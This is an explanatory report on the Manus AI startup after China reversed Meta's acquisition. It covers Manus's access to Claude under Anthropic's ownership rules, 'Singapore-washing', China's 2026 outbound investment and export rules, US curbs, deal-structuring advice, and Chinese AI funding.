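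The listing plan could put Manus above the 50% ownership line. If a company headquartered in Beijing owned all of the Singapore business, that business would be above the line no matter who owned shares in the Beijing company. Chinese regulators prefer this structure, but Manus would lose its access to Claude under it unless Anthropic made an exception. With a Cayman parent, it would be less clear whether Manus was above the line.

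Anthropic gave two reasons for the rule, according to The Decoder. Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and the companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, for example through distillation (training one model on another's answers). The first concern applies to Manus more now than it did in 2025, since Chinese authorities reportedly kept two of its founders from leaving the country. The second applies less, because Manus builds on other companies' models. But Tencent makes its own models, and the Beijing job openings include one for an engineer to work on language model algorithms.

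Free Malaysia Today notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. A restriction based on location alone would affect the Beijing office and a Chinese version of Manus, but it wouldn't stop a Singapore company from using the models on American servers.

The evidence about which models Manus uses dates from before the split. Amazon (2025) announced in December that Manus was getting models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. Manus's Slack entry lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The entry is undated but was online at the beginning of August 2026, a month before Manus became independent. Manus's owner was then either American or about to change, so the entry can't show whether Anthropic accepts Manus under its new shareholders. Neither Anthropic nor Manus has announced a decision.

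Buying Claude through Amazon would probably not avoid the rule, since The Decoder reports that the rule isn't limited to Anthropic's direct customers. Manus Flex might help a little, because an American business could bring its own access to Claude, but Anthropic might still object to a Chinese-owned company running the model on a customer's behalf.

Manus could keep operating without Claude because its harness can work with other models. But it would have fewer models to choose from, and the ability to choose among models is one of its main advantages over the model makers' own agents.

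### A Chinese version on Chinese models

Manus needs other suppliers in China anyway. Xiao wrote in late September that Manus was actively preparing a Chinese version, and Bianews' *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026) adds that Cue, the app for personal errands, was open only to users abroad. 凤凰网 found no public information about which model makers Manus will work with or on what terms.

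Alibaba is an obvious candidate. When Manus first came out in early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, personally promoted a partnership between Manus and Alibaba's Qwen team, according to 凤凰网. The two teams planned to reproduce all of Manus's functions using Qwen's open models on Chinese computing hardware. Manus then moved to Singapore, and Withers reports that it blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

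A version that ran well on Qwen would also protect Manus against losing American suppliers. Open models are especially useful for this because a company can download them and run them on rented servers without the maker's continued help. But some foreign customers might object to a Chinese-owned agent that also ran on a Chinese model, and the quality of the agent's work could fall.

Cue may be harder to adapt. Its agents have their own phone numbers, email addresses and wallets, while people in China do much of their messaging and paying inside a few large apps such as WeChat. 凤凰网 says the idea could stand out in China but that its fit with these apps is untested. Tencent could give Cue access to WeChat, but Tencent has its own agent to put there.

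### What changes for foreign customers and investors

Manus was a Meta subsidiary in spring 2026, and its largest outside shareholder is now Tencent. Any supplier check a business ran on Manus that spring is therefore out of date, even if the software hasn't changed.

Manus can give such a customer some reassurance. It stores data on American servers, and it says in its Slack entry that its model providers have agreed not to retain the data it sends them. Anthropic's first question, about what Chinese authorities could compel the company to do, is harder to answer. Xiao is the legal representative of the Beijing company and also runs the business abroad, so officials could pressure him in China over data held in Virginia, though that risk is not evidence that they have done so.

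American investors face a similar problem, since the buyback and the hiring in Beijing make it even harder to argue that Manus isn't Chinese under the US investment rules.

Gordon suggests that a Singapore identity might also have helped Manus get advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States restricts for Chinese buyers. Those restrictions matter less to Manus than to a model developer, because Manus can pay to use models that run on other companies' chips. They would matter more if Manus had to run open models itself, as it might after losing access to American models.

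## What has the case changed for other AI startups and their investors?

Chinese AI founders can no longer assume that moving their company to Singapore will let them sell it to an American buyer. China has tightened its rules on sending staff and technology abroad, and regulators have reportedly told some AI companies not to take American money without approval. Chinese investors have funded the leading AI companies generously, but most of the available figures predate the April order.

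### Why founders moved to Singapore

Manus took a fairly common route, in which founders hired engineers and built a product in China, moved the headquarters and key staff to Singapore, raised dollars from foreign funds, and hoped to sell the company to a foreign buyer or list it abroad. Critics call this "Singapore-washing". Forster and Kua describe it in *How China Block of AI Deal Could Stop ‘Singapore-Washing’* as a way for a start-up to distance itself legally and politically from Beijing. The practice isn't confined to AI; the fashion retailer Shein also moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Ang (2026) reported in March, in *The ‘Singapore-washing’ strategy starts to unwind*, that both governments were already looking closely at such companies' origins.

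When Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025, Caixin Global (2025) described it as joining a growing group of Chinese AI start-ups that put foreign markets first. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* gives several reasons for choosing Singapore: easier access to chips, friendlier trade relations with the West, and rules closer to what foreign investors expect. A company there could also hope to lose the "Chinese AI company" label, which puts off some American and European partners. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, adds that the move let Manus get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad.

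Investors also pushed companies to leave China. According to Morgan Lewis, American institutions faced questions about their exposure to China and passed the pressure on to venture funds, which made relocation a condition of investing. The funds' contracts could require a start-up to move key staff, close its Chinese operations and stop serving Chinese customers. Manus did most of this, but it may have done so on its own initiative, as its contract with Benchmark has not been published. These steps reassured American regulators, but they could look to Chinese regulators like a plan to take technology out of the country.

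*China Made Meta Give Back a $2 Billion Artificial Intelligence Acquisition*, a client note from the American law firm Shumaker, says Manus moved about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and dismissed about 80 people in China. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that Singapore-washing was supposed to be a deliberate strategy for running a company and "not really intended to be a last minute step". In her view, founders who build a real business in Singapore early may still be safe. The NDRC has not said whether it agrees.

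### Guidance to Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance

Chinese regulators began restricting other companies' funding before they decided the Manus case. On 24 April, three days before the order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Unnamed sources said the language model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun had received this guidance.

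Regulators had also decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance, which was not to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without clearance. Reuters first wrote that regulators had "told" ByteDance this, then corrected the wording to "decided on", according to the version by Sultan and Lamba. So ByteDance may not have heard about the restrictions by then.

The guidance is not a published rule, and neither the agencies nor the companies commented on it. Some later accounts describe it more broadly than Bloomberg did. *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) says the companies were advised not to accept "U.S. or other foreign investment" without clearance, while Bloomberg's sources mentioned only American money.

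No outlet has reported that Manus received the same guidance. If it did, that would be another reason why its October round included no named American investor.

### New rules from July to December

In April, Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) predicted that China would almost certainly broaden its security review of foreign investment to clearly cover cases like Manus. Since then, the main changes have instead been to the rules on what leaves China.

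The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on outbound investment on 1 June that took effect on 1 July. Article 13 forbids investors to transfer technology that China bans from export, including by sending engineers abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or organising training overseas. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says some Chinese investors had regarded such moves as a legal grey area. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* says technology on the restricted list can still be exported, but only with authorisation.

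The regulation's quoted wording applies only to technology that China already controls. The Jerusalem Post describes the regulation more broadly, as a ban on unapproved transfers of talent in sensitive sectors, aimed at moves like Manus's. But the export catalogue did not mention AI agents in July, so Article 13 alone would not clearly have stopped Manus from moving its engineers.

A draft catalogue published on 16 October could fill that gap. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including some related to agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The banned items would include agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government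 work. Manus doesn't fit that description, but a restricted entry might still cover its harness, depending on the final text.

The draft exempts access through websites, apps and other online services. A company in Beijing could therefore sell an agent to customers in Berlin without an export licence, but might need one to give the agent's code to its own subsidiary in Singapore. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft came out.

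Article 15 of the July regulation may matter more for a future sale. According to Charltons, it allows a security review of an outbound investment and of any later transfer or disposal of the assets, rights or shares involved. To reverse the Manus sale, China had to treat the purchase of a Singapore company as foreign investment *in China*. Under Article 15, officials could instead review the sale of such a company as a Chinese investor's disposal of an overseas investment. The article would probably have covered the Manus sale if the company's Chinese shareholders counted as outbound investors.

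The NDRC then issued more detailed revised measures, which replaced rules from 2017 and took effect on 1 December. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) says the measures apply to individual residents as well as companies, so they may cover founders who personally hold foreign shares. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) cites observers who think the measures complete the system that the July regulation began.

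They also allow China to restrict foreign companies that harm Chinese investors. According to Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026), a Chinese investor must report direct losses of $100 million or more from discriminatory measures abroad. The newspaper connects this power with American orders such as the one to sell TikTok. This power gives a foreign buyer with business in China more to lose in a dispute, though it has little to do with start-ups that want to leave the country.

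No second order to undo a foreign purchase of an AI company appears to have become public by early December. Public cases were also rare before Manus. Tao cites a 2005 bid by the private equity firm Carlyle for XCMG, a construction machinery maker, and a 2018 deal between the retailers Yonghui and Zhongbai. The lack of new cases could mean that regulators have not found another deal to stop, or that companies now drop such deals before they become public.

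### American policymakers also want fewer of these deals

While Chinese officials worry about losing technology, the US government wants to keep American money out of Chinese AI so that it doesn't fund a rival. Senator John Cornyn attacked Benchmark's investment on those grounds in 2025. On 22 October 2026, the day the NDRC's revised measures came out, the Treasury Department proposed a ban on investment in Chinese AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the ban would prevent adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

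The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is concerned that China's new rules give officials too much discretion, creating risks for foreign firms in China, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thinks it is too early to say that companies will substantially change their relationships with Chinese partners.

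Each government's rules also make the other's harder to satisfy. Morgan Lewis points out that the Manus order weakens any company's argument to American regulators that it has left China. When the firm wrote in May, investors could not get a formal answer from Treasury in advance because it had not yet set up the advisory procedure that Congress had ordered.

### What lawyers now advise, and how it would have changed the Manus deal

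Law firms published advice for buyers and investors within weeks of the order. They recommend more checks, and they earn money from careful deals, but their suggestions address specific problems in Meta's deal with Manus.

The first is to find out where a company's technology and staff came from. Shumaker tells buyers to ask where the main research took place, how the intellectual property moved abroad and whether Chinese regulators approved the move. *How deep does China look?* (O'Mahony and Zhao, 2026) similarly advises investors to ask how an asset left China as well as who owns it now. Meta almost certainly knew that Manus was Chinese in origin. Shumaker says Manus had not sought Chinese approval for its relocation, which a closer check would have shown. Negotiations lasted about ten days, so Meta had little time to look into what the lack of approval meant.

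The second is to ask for clearance before closing. O'Melveny says parties may need to reconsider whether to approach the NDRC first, especially when a foreign company is buying important Chinese technology. Morgan Lewis suggests making the deal conditional on clearance or on a decision that the review doesn't apply. It estimates that a review can take about 150 working days, or seven months, if officials extend it. If Meta had filed when it announced the purchase on 29 December 2025, it might have had to wait until about August 2026.

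If Meta had waited for clearance before closing, it would not have paid $2 billion or had shared systems to separate when China prohibited the deal. But the sellers would have been worse off. Benchmark may have received about $300 million, which it could keep because the sale had closed before China intervened. If Meta had waited, Benchmark would still have owned its shares in a company that no American firm could buy. Sellers therefore have a reason to prefer a quick sale, and a buyer that insists on waiting may lose the deal to one that will close sooner.

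Another suggestion is to put part of the price in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until an agreed date or event. Suppose Meta had put 20% of a $2 billion price in escrow for a year. The sellers would have received $1.6 billion at closing, and the other $400 million would still have been in the account when the order came. If Meta had then resold Manus for only $1 billion, the escrow could have covered 40% of its loss.

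China's review rules set no deadline for examining a completed purchase, so no escrow period is certain to be long enough. Shumaker also recommends indemnities, in which the sellers promise to compensate the buyer. These can last longer than an escrow account, but they are hard to collect on once a venture fund has paid its proceeds out to its own investors.

Finally, buyers can pay less. If a buyer saw a 25% chance of an order and thought it would then lose $1 billion on resale, it would want at least $250 million off the price to cover its expected loss. But nobody has enough cases to estimate the probability. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore whom Shumaker quotes, says "no clever deal structure can price out" the risk of a reversal.

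Companies can also reduce the risk by licensing technology or forming partnerships, which Morgan Lewis suggests as alternatives to acquisitions. Meta could have paid Manus to run an agent inside Meta's advertising tools without buying the company. China's draft export catalogue also exempts this kind of online access. But Meta would have depended on an outside supplier and could not have kept Manus from working with Meta's competitors.

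Small shareholders also need protection, because the Chinese review can cover some minority stakes. Even if an investor's stake is too small for a review, an order against someone else's deal could block that investor's chance to sell.

### Are founders still moving?

The evidence on relocation is mostly opinion, and no public count shows how many AI start-ups have moved to Singapore, cancelled a move or returned to China since April. StepFun is one company known to be moving back towards China. Bloomberg reported that it was unwinding its foreign entities before a possible Hong Kong listing, a process that could take months and lead to a large tax bill.

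Most of the people interviewed in Singapore for *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) expected companies to change how they expand rather than stop. Ellen Cheng, a Chinese entrepreneur there, said the AI founders she works with were largely unfazed and already knew that Chinese law still applied to them. Celia Yin, whose firm helps Chinese companies set up in the region, described a "wait-and-see" approach. Liu Tingting, a lawyer, expected investment in sensitive sectors to slow as companies sought more approvals. All three spoke before the July rules took effect, and Cheng and Yin work with companies that want to expand through Singapore.

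The DIGITIMES Asia headline *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* suggests that the case has increased departures. That could happen if founders decide to leave before they have much technology in China for regulators to protect. Official figures show that China's outbound direct investment reached $128.62 billion in the first nine months of 2026, growth that Xinhua describes as steady, but they can't confirm that more startups are leaving because the total covers every industry.

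Singapore's government has to keep both of its large trading partners satisfied. Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* describes the government as highly sensitive to the "Singapore washing" label. In 2024, former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong said Chinese companies were welcome because they brought jobs, technology and markets, as long as they were open about their origins. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, thinks that the city's predictable laws and credibility with both Asian and Western investors still attract such companies, but that hosting them exposes it to geopolitical pressure.

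The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects founders to separate their businesses more cleanly, keeping their Chinese research in one company and creating an international one that could be sold to Western buyers. Manus's founders discussed a similar split in 2025. But a Western buyer would probably want the technology and the engineers, and the new Chinese rules are meant to control those transfers.

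### Can Chinese money replace foreign money?

In the pessimistic view, the order stops Chinese founders from selling their companies to foreign buyers and leaves them short of capital. Bloomberg warns that the restrictions could cut Chinese technology companies off from the venture funding that supported them for two decades, much of it from American pension funds and university endowments.

But much of that money had left before the Manus sale. Osawa, in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds*, reported that American capital had stopped flowing to Chinese funds on a large scale by the time Sequoia announced its split from HSG in 2023. According to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025), American investors supplied less than 2% of venture funding for Chinese technology companies in early 2025. That figure probably leaves out American money in funds with Chinese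 managers, so the true share may have been higher.

Chinese AI companies were raising far more by early 2026, according to data from the research firm Zero2IPO that OODA Loop reports.

| January to March 2026 | Amount raised | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | More than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) | Up 185% |
| All venture capital and private equity investment | 234.4 billion yuan | Up more than 15% |

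If the first figure is part of the second, AI's share of the total rose from about 19% to 47%, while investment in everything else fell by about a quarter. Moonshot and two other model developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were among the companies that raised the most. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) also found that AI was taking a growing share of a venture market that was still below its 2021 peak, and that investors were becoming more selective. A small AI start-up may therefore struggle to raise money even in a record quarter. The Zero2IPO figures end before the April order, so they can't show its effect.

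An optimistic reading of the October round is that Chinese investors can take the place of foreign buyers. Huxiu's *Manus 16个月* (2026) argued in July that selling a Chinese product to a foreign buyer through an offshore company no longer worked, and that sales to Chinese buyers and independent listings would replace it. It called Manus the first test of that route. Manus has since raised more than $500 million, after Chinese investors reportedly provided $2 billion for the buyback.

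The October round is good evidence that a famous AI company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can raise money without American investors, but much weaker evidence that a company with ten employees and no sales can. Three of the five investors also owned Manus already and had a reason to protect the money they had just paid for it.

Replacing foreign buyers looks harder than replacing foreign investors. Founders and early backers usually need a sale or listing to turn their shares into cash, and Manus is not expected to begin a Hong Kong listing before 2027. In the buyback, mostly Chinese investors paid a much lower multiple of revenue than Meta had. Meta had been ordered to sell, and regulators reportedly kept new bidders out, so the August price is a poor guide to what a willing seller would get. It does suggest how much cheaper a company can become when foreigners can't bid.
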